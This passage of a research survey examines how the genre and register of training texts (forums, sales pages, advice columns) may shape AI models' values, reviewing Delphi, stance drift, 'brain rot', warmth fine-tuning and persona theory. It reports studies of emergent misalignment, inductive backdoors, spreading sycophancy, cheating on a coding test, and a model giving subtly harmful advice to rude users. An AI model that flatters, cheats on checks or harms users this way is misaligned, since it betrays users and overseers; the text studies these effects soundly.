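This experiment shows that models connect a style of narration with a judgement even when the facts stay the same, but it varied prompts, so it doesn't show what training on the forum would do. Format also affected the verdict. Two structured prompts that differed in such things as the position of the instructions and the order of verdict and explanation produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. An assistant that has learned to open with a verdict, as commenters on this forum often do, might therefore reach different conclusions from one that explains first.

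### Does a register express a value?

Researchers in Biber's tradition explain the typical features of a register by their function, so those features need not reflect a moral outlook. An encyclopedia article about child mortality leaves out the word "tragic" because readers consult it for facts and many editors have to agree on the text, though those editors may care deeply about the subject. Forum users answering a tenant hedge because they haven't seen the lease, and a columnist gives orders because a reader asked for some. On this view, a model that learns these registers has only learned what to write in different situations, and its priorities need not change. A doctor similarly writes one way in a journal and speaks another way at a bedside.

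The argument is strong for human writers but weaker once their text is converted into training pairs. The doctor knows which situation they are in, but a training pair made from a sales page may contain no sign that a seller wrote the answer, so the model could learn selling as the normal way to respond. Labeling the sources might prevent this. Li and colleagues' model behaved differently depending on whether a sentence in the prompt referred to an AI assistant or to web search, which suggests that a model can keep its sources separate when they are labeled in the data.

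The argument also explains wording better than content. On a sales page, leaving out drawbacks helps sell the product just as praise does. If a rewriting model tones down only the praise, the user still gets advice that favours buying, and that preference is an expressed value even when the prose is calm.

A good test therefore looks at decisions, in situations where the original register has no job to do.

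| Source genre | If only the register carries over | If the norm carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Forums | More "I", more hedges and more invented anecdotes | Personal stories outweigh statistics when the two conflict |
| Encyclopedias | Impersonal sentences and few direct instructions | Fewer recommendations, even when the user asks for one |
| Marketing copy | More praise and imperatives | More unprompted recommendations to buy, and fewer drawbacks |
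| Advice columns and r/AmItheAsshole | More "you should" | More verdicts about who is at fault, even when nobody asked |

Suppose a user says their phone is three years old and asks how to make the battery last longer. An assistant that had absorbed the norm of marketing copy would be more likely to suggest a new phone. If training on marketing copy makes the assistant's advertisements livelier but doesn't change this answer, the assistant has picked up only the register. The prediction for the last row is that an assistant asked to help with a message to a sister who cancelled dinner will comment on whether the sister behaved badly before it drafts anything.

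Matching topics is especially important for r/AmItheAsshole. Nearly all of its posts are about personal conflicts, so a model trained on them might give more verdicts simply because its training data contains more quarrels.

### Delphi, a model trained on moral judgements

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that judges everyday actions in a few words. Its training data drew on Reddit and an advice column. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind Web Reconstruction, fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million examples of moral judgement. About 87% of the examples came directly from one dataset, Social Chemistry 101.

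Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built the *Social Chemistry 101* dataset from 104,000 one-line situations. They took 32,000 post titles from r/confessions, 30,000 from r/AmItheAsshole, 12,000 titles from the Dear Abby archive and 30,000 sentences from a collection of short everyday stories. For each situation, crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule had to combine an action with a judgement, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am".

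Delphi's developers split each social rule into a query ("running the blender at 5am") and an answer ("it's rude"). They made more examples by adding context, turning actions into questions and reversing some of the judgements so that the model could learn to disagree.

Crowdworkers wrote the norms in Social Chemistry, responding to problems taken from sources such as Dear Abby and Reddit. The dataset did not include Abby's replies or the Reddit commenters' verdicts. Another of Delphi's sources did contain long Reddit posts, but the developers used only its short scenarios, which crowdworkers had written. Reddit mainly influenced the choice of questions, since about 60% of the Social Chemistry situations came from its confessions and quarrels.

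Delphi's judgments matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of new examples. They could also change with context. Ignoring a friend's phone call was rude, for example, but acceptable after a fight. The public soon found worse answers. Carnegie Council reported that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children acceptable and spending $15 billion wasteful, and that visitors easily drew out racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required visitors to accept terms before asking anything. Jiang and colleagues themselves also report that Delphi rated genocide "okay" if it created jobs, and drum practice "okay" at 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm.

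A milder example shows the effect of the data more clearly. Nautilus reported that Delphi answered the input "being adopted" with "It's okay". Being adopted doesn't require anyone's approval, but every answer in Delphi's training data was a judgement, so the model treated every input as conduct to approve or condemn. The conversion template caused this, and would probably have done so with situations from any genre.

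Talat and colleagues made several objections:

- **Delphi mixes up different kinds of judgement.** It answered "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a health matter, and "you shouldn't" about a Mormon drinking coffee, which is a religious one.
- **The data are not diverse.** All the underlying datasets relied on Reddit to some degree, and where researchers had recorded the annotators' backgrounds, most were white and lived in the United States.
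- **A model that issues moral judgements is prescribing.** The developers called Delphi descriptive, but its outputs state how people ought to act.
- **An average of opinions cannot replace ethics.** People revise moral norms through debate and dissent, and a model trained on one moment's opinions takes no part in that.
- **Nobody is accountable.** A model cannot answer for its decisions, and it is unclear who should.

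The second objection needs some qualification because Reddit supplied many of Delphi's situations but few of its norms. The annotators' backgrounds therefore matter more than those of Reddit's users. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires, supports this reading. Delphi's answers were somewhat inconsistent but tended to mirror the principles of the demographic groups that did the annotation.

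In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They also argued that conflicting judgements can still be useful training data, since moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They conceded that Delphi mainly reflects the 21st-century United States.

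Delphi's developers also tried to reduce its biases. Crowdworkers corrected its answers to 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and the developers trained a new version on the results. To test it, they combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups in statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". The original Delphi disagreed with 1.30% of the statements and the new version with 0.68%.

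The survey comparison is less convincing than the other replies. A survey measures what share of people hold a view, but Delphi's output was "It's rude", with no mention of who thought so. "Most of our American annotators would call this rude" would have conveyed the same prediction without sounding like a ruling. Here the register affected how much moral authority the answer seemed to have, even if the developers never meant to claim any.

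Jiang, Hwang and colleagues have since described Delphi more cautiously, as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they state that its annotators were mostly educated and white. In that paper, Delphi matched the annotators more often than GPT-4 did (92.8% against 79.5%), but it had a considerable advantage because it had trained on labels from the same datasets that supplied the test.

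Social Chemistry 101 includes labels from 50 people for each of 400 crowd-written rules, drawn equally from r/confessions, r/AmItheAsshole, Dear Abby and the short stories. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared language models' responses with those labels. Researchers could also use the labels to test whether more people agree with rules inspired by an advice column than with rules inspired by a forum.

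Forbes and colleagues reduced forum posts to their titles and asked crowdworkers for rules. *Follow the Norm* later reversed this process by giving a language model a situation and a rule, and asking for a short Reddit post that illustrates the rule without mentioning social norms. A register classifier would identify such posts as forum text, but their norms would come from crowdworkers and their wording from a language model.

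## What happens to a model when its training texts are changed?

A seller's habit of leaving out drawbacks affects an assistant's users only if the model learns it in training. Researchers can look for such effects by changing a model's training texts and comparing its behaviour, but changing the texts usually alters several things at once. Suppose a developer replaces forum replies about rental deposits with encyclopedia articles on tenancy law. The subject changes from personal disputes to statutes, the information probably becomes more reliable, the hostility to landlords disappears, and the language becomes impersonal. If the new model then gives tenants more cautious advice, the cause could be the change in subject, quality, stance or register.

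### Changing the stance of the responses

Stance has the clearest evidence of the four. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

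The researchers then asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Every question called for a judgement, as in "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They measured the answers in three steps:

1. The model answered each question five times.
2. GPT-4o read each answer and estimated the probability that it supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.
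3. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the five answers and then over all the questions on the topic.

The result is a stance distribution, three numbers that add up to 1. The drift magnitude M is the change in one of those numbers between two points in training:

M(s) = v_after(s) − v_before(s)

Here v(s) is the average probability of stance s. If the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude for neutrality would be +0.38. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

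Of the training examples that most resembled the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were classified as neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were classified as supportive. The trained models moved in the same directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the supportive share by 0.15. Nearly all of the WildChat model's shift happened in the first 9% of training steps. Both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes were side effects.

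However, the "neutral" label covers both balanced discussions and refusals to discuss a topic. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of WildChat's neutrality therefore came from GPT-3.5's refusals rather than from the norms of a human genre such as encyclopedia writing.

The two datasets also differ in subject, style and the model that wrote the responses, and WildChat supplied over five times as many training examples. The comparison shows that models tend to adopt the prevailing stance of their SFT data, but not how much they would have shifted if the datasets had differed only in stance.

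A newer experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues, reported in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), comes closer to isolating stance. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They built 11 training sets from the same questions and changed only the answers, raising the share that matched one group's majority from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The models replied with the number of an option, so their answers could not differ in register.

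To measure the outcome, the researchers counted the questions on which a model gave each group's majority answer, n₁ and n₂, and calculated an agreement score:

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. When tested on reworded versions of questions from the training set, they sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data. A model that mirrored a training set with 70% Democratic answers, for example, would score 0.7. The models also moved towards the larger group on questions the training set had not covered, though by less. Asking them to reason before they answered reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the preference.

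If ordinary prose works the same way, a source genre could have more influence than its share of the data suggests. Suppose 70% of a dataset's examples about buying a phone come from sellers and the rest from independent reviewers. The resulting assistant might take the sellers' side in more than 70% of its answers.

But multiple-choice training may not transfer to prose. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), models learned to match survey responses by producing only the letter of an option. Their choices on other survey topics also shifted, but their free-form answers showed no discernible change. Bhatia and colleagues' study is therefore an important complement to Liu and colleagues', because its models trained on prose and answered in prose.

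### Does later training remove the change?

Preference optimisation could erase a stance that the SFT data taught. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with two widely used preference datasets and three methods:

- PPO trains a separate model to predict which responses people prefer, then rewards the assistant for responses that score well. It also penalises the assistant for moving far from the SFT model.
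- DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using the SFT model as a reference.
- SimPO also trains on the pairs, but without a reference model.

Most stances changed little. On abortion, for example, the supportive share rose by between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the method. Support for action on climate change rose more, by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, so the researchers understate some of their results when they describe the drift as minimal.

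They attribute the general stability of stances to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. This is also modest evidence that register has little effect on stances, since training that favoured one style over another usually left them roughly unchanged. But a forum post and an encyclopedia article differ in style much more than two chatbot answers do, and a larger difference might have a larger effect.

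To test the effect of a clear contrast, the researchers had another model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supportive responses and others to prefer the opposing ones. The small Llama model that had already been trained on WildChat changed a great deal under DPO. On immigration, its share of supportive responses rose by 0.53 after training on the supportive preference, and its share of opposing responses rose by 0.46 after training on the opposing one. On abortion, its share of opposing responses rose by 0.90.

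PPO barely changed that model's stance on immigration. It had more effect after training on Alpaca, where the opposing share rose by 0.37. However, the published drift figures for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca are identical, so one set is probably a copying error. Preference optimisation can reverse a stance learned in SFT, but common preference datasets seldom contain the contrast needed to do so.

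Google DeepMind's interpretability team found similar stability in commercial models, which it reported in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only, and fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data. It then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered:

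- dilemmas in which a model could make a harmful choice, and whether it recognised that it was being tested;
- harmful requests, and harmless requests that looked harmful;
- a programming task in which the model could cheat to get a better time;
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across these tests. This surprised the team, which now plans to focus more of its safety work on SFT. The team also cautioned that other model families and future versions of Gemini might behave differently. That caution seems justified, because a model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO in the open Olmo 3 family, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

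The Gemini comparison varied the amount of training but not the texts. It therefore supports the idea that the effects of pretraining and SFT can last until release, but it can't show which texts caused them. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two stages, so some of the behaviour may have come from pretraining documents rather than instruction data. The tests were about safety, so a model could pass them all and still suggest a new phone to someone who asked about battery life.

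Further SFT changes a model's stance more effectively than DPO. Liu and colleagues started with 11 models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from almost none to almost total. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought all of them close to an even split. DPO on a balanced dataset left them near their original positions, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. The order in which a developer uses its sources could therefore matter. Sales pages in an early round of SFT might have little lasting influence if a later round covers the same questions from the buyer's side.

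### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort English web pages by register, then pretrained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter base model on each of the nine main CORE registers. They also trained models on two subregisters, on pages that were both instructions and informational description, and on unsorted web text. Each model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with some repetition where a register was scarce. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

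| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages labeled both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| Unsorted web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person (subregister) | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to or instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News (subregister) | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
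| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

Opinion writing, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, did better than the researchers expected. Adding it to a mixture of how-to and descriptive pages raised average accuracy from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best result in the study. News did worse than forum discussion, although many people would consider news better writing. Informational persuasion, the register of advertisements and commercial sites, beat only machine-translated text and lyrics.

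Subject matter probably explains part of the ranking. The how-to model did very well on a test of physical common sense but poorly on one of academic subjects, and the researchers suggest that instructions contain more about handling objects. The opinion model did well on social reasoning and everyday knowledge, perhaps because reviews and personal blogs contain more about those topics. The datasets also differ in quality, most obviously the machine-translated text. The researchers trained only one model per dataset, so tiny gaps, such as the one between opinion and how-to text, mean little.

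Even the test about social situations has correct answers, so it doesn't show what a model prioritizes when reasonable people disagree. The models also had no supervised fine-tuning, and therefore no assistant persona to examine.

The results could still affect assistants' values indirectly. A developer who wanted higher scores might add opinion pages and remove sales pages and forum threads, which would change the attitudes in the base model's training data. If the developer checked only accuracy, they would not notice the effect on the model's values.

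*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026) tested nine language models after further training on 30 million tokens of either formal or informal Quebec French. Scores changed by at most 2.0% on one grammar test and 4.8% on another. But the models trained on formal text understood Quebec expressions better, by an average of 5.3 points. Informal training lowered that score in eight of the nine models and raised the score for standard French expressions in all nine.

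Informal text did not teach regional expressions best, though one might have expected it to. This suggests that guesses about what a model will learn from a register, whether idioms or values, can be wrong. The experiment doesn't fully isolate register, because the formal and informal texts came from different sources and may well have covered different subjects. It also measured only language ability. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the source documents, rewriting prompt and model, but it too focused on data quality.

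### Training on popular and attention-seeking posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, did look for changes in character. They continued training four existing assistants on posts from Twitter/X, then gave each a short round of SFT on 5,000 Alpaca examples. They compared "junk" posts with control posts, using two definitions of junk:

- **Engagement.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
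- **Content.** GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts. Junk included conspiracy theories, clickbait, promotional material and boasts about holidays or relationships, while control posts were accurate, thoughtful or educational. Human judgements matched 76% of its labels.

Each dataset contained about 1.22 million tokens. The researchers assessed personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model reads about a situation and chooses what to do. The test covers eight traits, and the most striking result was for psychopathy, scored here from 0 to 100.

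| Model | Before | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Content: control | Content: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Only one of the four models showed the large increase. In that model, training on the control posts raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise. Much of the change therefore came from further training on Twitter/X rather than from junk in particular. In Qwen3, all four kinds of training reduced the score sharply.

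Llama's psychopathy score also did not rise steadily with the amount of junk. After training on a mixture of 80% content junk and 20% control posts, the model scored 9.3, lower than after training on control posts alone.

Llama's responses to harmful instructions are stronger evidence of a change in behaviour, because the model had to write an answer. GPT-4o rated the risk of these responses, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale where higher is worse. Llama scored 61.4 before the experiment, 68.0 after training on engagement control posts and 88.8 after training on engagement junk. The gap between junk and control was 20.8 points for Llama, 16.8 for the smallest Qwen model, and 1.2 and 7.4 for two other Qwen models.

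In two later comparisons that are more informative about source genre, the researchers trained Llama on a random sample of Twitter/X posts and, separately, on C4, a general collection of web text, with the same number of tokens and the same procedure. The risk score rose to 83.1 after the random posts and 75.2 after C4. Ordinary posts were therefore nearly as harmful as the most viral ones, and general web text also weakened the model's safeguards. The difference between the two scores might reflect genre, but posts and web pages also differ in length and subject. The researchers did not report personality scores for these two models.

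Xing and colleagues also analysed the language of the posts. Engagement junk scored 0.175 for negative sentiment, compared with 0.058 for its control posts, and contained more anger and about four times as many first-person singular pronouns. Content junk had roughly twice as many attention markers, such as hashtags, capitals and exclamation marks, as its control posts. The researchers regard these differences in stance and register as possible explanations, but acknowledge that they did not separate out subjects such as misinformation.

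The researchers tested the effects of post popularity and length on Llama's abilities separately. When the model reasoned step by step, training on popular rather than unpopular posts lowered its accuracy on science questions by 16.6 points, and training on short rather than long posts lowered it by 10.0. The model never saw how many likes a post had, so the effect of popularity must have come from something in the text, perhaps its subject, mood or wording. The researchers did not repeat this test for personality.

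Xing and colleagues partly repaired the Llama model with general instruction data, increasing the amount from 5,000 examples to 50,000, but its risk score on harmful instructions was still 17.4 points worse than before the experiment. This was a harder task than in Liu and colleagues' study, where the second round of SFT covered the same questions as the first, and general examples may do little to correct a problem they don't address.

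### Can a personality test show how a model will behave?

A model can describe itself as patient and still give impatient answers. To test self-description fairly, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave its 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary writing. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity.

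*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar mismatch between models' self-descriptions and their choices. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most favoured impulsive actions in scenarios built from the same self-rating statements.

These findings weaken the evidence from Wang, Zhuang and Liu's experiment with court opinions, technical forums and other texts, because the experiment relied on a personality questionnaire. Xing and colleagues can better defend their results. They argue that TRAIT tests a model's decisions in concrete situations, so its scores don't depend on an accurate self-description. The test also includes many versions of each situation, which makes it less sensitive to the wording of a single question.

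The defence is only partly convincing. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) notes that many supposedly behavioural tests are built much like questionnaires and don't resemble real conversations. TRAIT has this problem because the model picks its answers from a list. Training on survey answers changed models' multiple-choice responses without visibly changing their prose, and the same could be true of Llama's psychopathy score. A score of 75.7 means that the model often picked the callous option on a test, which isn't enough to establish that it would treat a grieving user callously.

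*Value Drifts* avoids this difficulty by using GPT-4o to classify the stance of freely written answers. This measure covers only whether an answer supports or opposes something, so it would miss a tendency to assign blame or recommend a purchase.

### The same content as documents and as answers

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared documents with instruction data made from them, which none of the experiments above did. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They first fine-tuned four assistants on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 17% and 35% of the time.

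The researchers tested whether human-written text could have the same effect. They identified patterns of internal activity that could cause the harmful behaviour and searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most strongly. They found many stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. But when a language model rewrote the same content as instructions and responses, training on the pairs did produce misalignment, even in models other than the one used to find the documents.

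One of the strongest reasons to study conversion separately from pretraining is that a text's format may change what a model learns from it. A villain's speech in a story teaches a model how villains talk, but the same ideas in a response to a user may teach it how an assistant talks. Sales pages might likewise affect a model's advice more when rewritten as an assistant's answers than when left as ordinary web pages.

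The experiment didn't isolate which part of the conversion mattered. The pairs were structured differently from the documents, and a language model had also written them in its own words. Vetter and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. The rewriting may also have changed the content by making the harmful ideas more explicit.

### Separating subject, quality, stance and register

The table shows which features of the text differed between the conditions of each experiment. It leaves out the Gemini comparison, which used the same texts throughout. Several entries are inferences from the design, because few of the researchers measured all four features.

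| Study | Subject | Quality | Stance | Register | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, SFT | Different | Probably different | Different | Different | Stance of written answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Same | Same | Different | Same | Multiple-choice opinions |
| Myntti and colleagues | Different | Different | Different | Different | Knowledge and reasoning |
| *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* | Probably different | Unclear | Unclear | Different | Grammar and expressions |
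| Xing and colleagues | Probably different | Different | Different | Different | Ability, safety and personality test |
| Vetter and colleagues | Similar | Unclear | Unclear | Different | Harmful written answers |

Only Liu and colleagues' experiment isolates a single feature of the training texts, the stance they take. That experiment and the free-form answers in *Value Drifts* are good evidence that training on one-sided responses produces a one-sided model, even when nobody intended to teach an opinion. No experiment here changes register alone and then measures values.

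Source genres therefore most plausibly shape an assistant's values through the opinions and omissions that survive conversion. A dataset of rewritten sales pages that consistently favour buying resembles the one-sided training sets in these studies, even if its prose is neutral. There is much weaker evidence that hedges, exclamation marks or first-person anecdotes have an effect on their own. The main reason not to dismiss that possibility is Vetter and colleagues' finding that similar content had different effects in different forms.

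## How could a way of writing change a model's character?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers made from sales pages, and the model then suggests a new phone to a user who only asked how to make a battery last longer. Perhaps the model copied some sales phrases, and those phrases led to the suggestion. Perhaps it has become more likely to answer as a salesperson would. Or the training answers may have recommended purchases so often that the model would have learned to recommend them whatever style the answers were written in.

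### Imitation of wording

SFT trains a model to reproduce exact wording, so the model will certainly imitate its training text to some degree. A model trained on enough lines like "Lock in a lower rate today" will write more imperatives. If imitation were the only effect, a new register would change the assistant's style but not its facts or recommendations.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came close to testing this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The dataset had 3,667 message pairs, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training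 language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, where the chance of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. Yet most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

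Fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause either. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on direct, emotionally neutral ("cold") versions of the same replies. The models' error rates then ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before.

If models only imitated friendly phrases, we wouldn't expect these errors. But a reply rewritten to validate the user may also have become slightly more agreeable in substance. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, asked whether such side effects come from warmth itself or from how researchers build the data. They found that warmth training also made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety training. Pairing warm, calming replies with disagreeable users reduced the problem. The effect of a way of writing may therefore depend on what accompanies it in the training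 data.

### Inference about the author

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers another explanation. A base model has to predict text by many kinds of people. To continue a forum thread well, it must represent the posters' goals and personalities as well as their vocabulary. The paper argues that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, credit the general idea to earlier writers.

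On this theory, training on a request and its response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that request.

A strict version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If c is a possible character and D is the training data, then:

P(c | D) = P(D | c) × P(c) / P(D)

P(c) is the probability of the character before training, and P(D | c) is the probability that this character would write the data. P(D) is the overall probability of the data across all characters.

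Here is an invented example with only two characters, a careful adviser with a starting probability of 90% and a salesperson with 10%. A training pair answers the battery question by enthusiastically praising the latest phone. The salesperson would write such an answer 60% of the time and the adviser 10% of the time. After one example, the probability of the salesperson is:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

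A second, independent example of the same kind raises it to 80%, and a third to 96%. Other answers would have different effects:

| Training answer | Salesperson would write it | Adviser would write it | Probability of salesperson after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic praise for a new phone | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Calm recommendation of a new phone | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Enthusiastic but sound tips on saving the battery | 20% | 10% | 18% |
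| Enthusiastic praise, after the user asked for an advertisement | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Both register and content can be evidence about the author. In this example, a rewriting model that removes the enthusiasm weakens the evidence that the author is a salesperson, but much of that evidence remains in the content. Promotional language that the user asked for has no effect, because either character would have written it.

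A network doesn't carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence. The calculation is still useful for working out what the theory predicts.

### Insecure code and old bird names

The theory accounts well for emergent misalignment. In the original experiments (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), models trained on insecure code sometimes said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. They usually still refused openly harmful requests, unlike models fine-tuned to accept them.

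The model no longer becomes broadly misaligned when the user's message in each training pair explicitly asks for insecure code, even though the responses are the same. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips a vulnerability into a program is probably malicious or careless, while someone who supplies one on request is just following instructions. This case corresponds to the last row of the table.

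Evidence from a model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model. The most influential pattern also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Amplifying this pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour. These results suggest that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model could already represent.

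One experiment bears more directly on register. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In an example that Marks and colleagues cite, it said that the United States had 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889.

An old name and a modern one can refer to the same bird, so a difference in wording changed much more than the model's vocabulary. But the experiment shifted the era the model seemed to come from, and it is easier to guess someone's era from old words than to guess their priorities. Ye and colleagues also point out that a list of bird names is an obviously engineered dataset. In ordinary instruction data, clues about different authors would be mixed together and might cancel out.

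If a trait belongs to a model's character, it should also appear when the topic changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on sycophantic or unsafe answers to questions from one subject at a time. Models trained to flatter users on questions about law flattered them almost as often on questions about finance, security or sport. Unsafe advice also spread to other subjects, but less completely. If promotional enthusiasm spreads as flattery did, training on sales pages about phones could also affect an assistant's advice about loans. The results don't prove that the traits spread through a change in character, since a model could also learn flattery as a general habit.

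### What characters do base models already contain?

If training selects among existing characters, it should matter which ones a base model can already represent. *The Assistant Axis* maps some of these characters. The researchers told three finished models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked them 240 questions in each role. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and compared it with the model's activity as the ordinary assistant. The axis is the direction from the average role to the assistant.

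The roles nearest to the assistant included generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. Fool, zealot and narcissist were among the furthest away in two of the models. Traits such as calm and methodical were each close to the assistant in at least one model, while flippant and sarcastic were distant.

When the researchers pushed base models in this direction, the models produced helpful characters such as therapists, consultants and coaches, and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose less often. Later training adds other features, including the knowledge that the assistant is an AI.

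### Learning from characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an assistant can pick up traits from human characters it never plays. A language model wrote a dialogue between two people, usually one who needed help and one who gave it, and then added third-person narration. In the training data, a user asked for a story and the assistant replied with the whole narrated dialogue. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models in ordinary conversations.

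In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about everyday situations, such as planning a trip. In 100 of the stories (1.7%), the person asking for help suddenly insulted the helper, who stayed friendly but began to give subtly harmful advice. In the rest, both people were polite and the advice was good.

For the test, another model played users who needed advice in 12 new situations. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, but never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. In one conversation about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, the assistant began with sensible warnings but suggested bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

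The researchers found the same pattern in another model, Kimi-K2.6, but its results are harder to interpret because it sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even before training on the stories. It apparently treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and reversed that advice to please the user.

A second experiment tested preferences that no character expressed in words. The helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets or emotional problems, but the narration suggested which kind of task they liked. In one story, the helper's fingers pause over the keyboard before a useful answer about spreadsheets. The researchers removed any story that stated the preference outright, trained Kimi on 4,000 stories of each type, and then asked it to choose between tasks.

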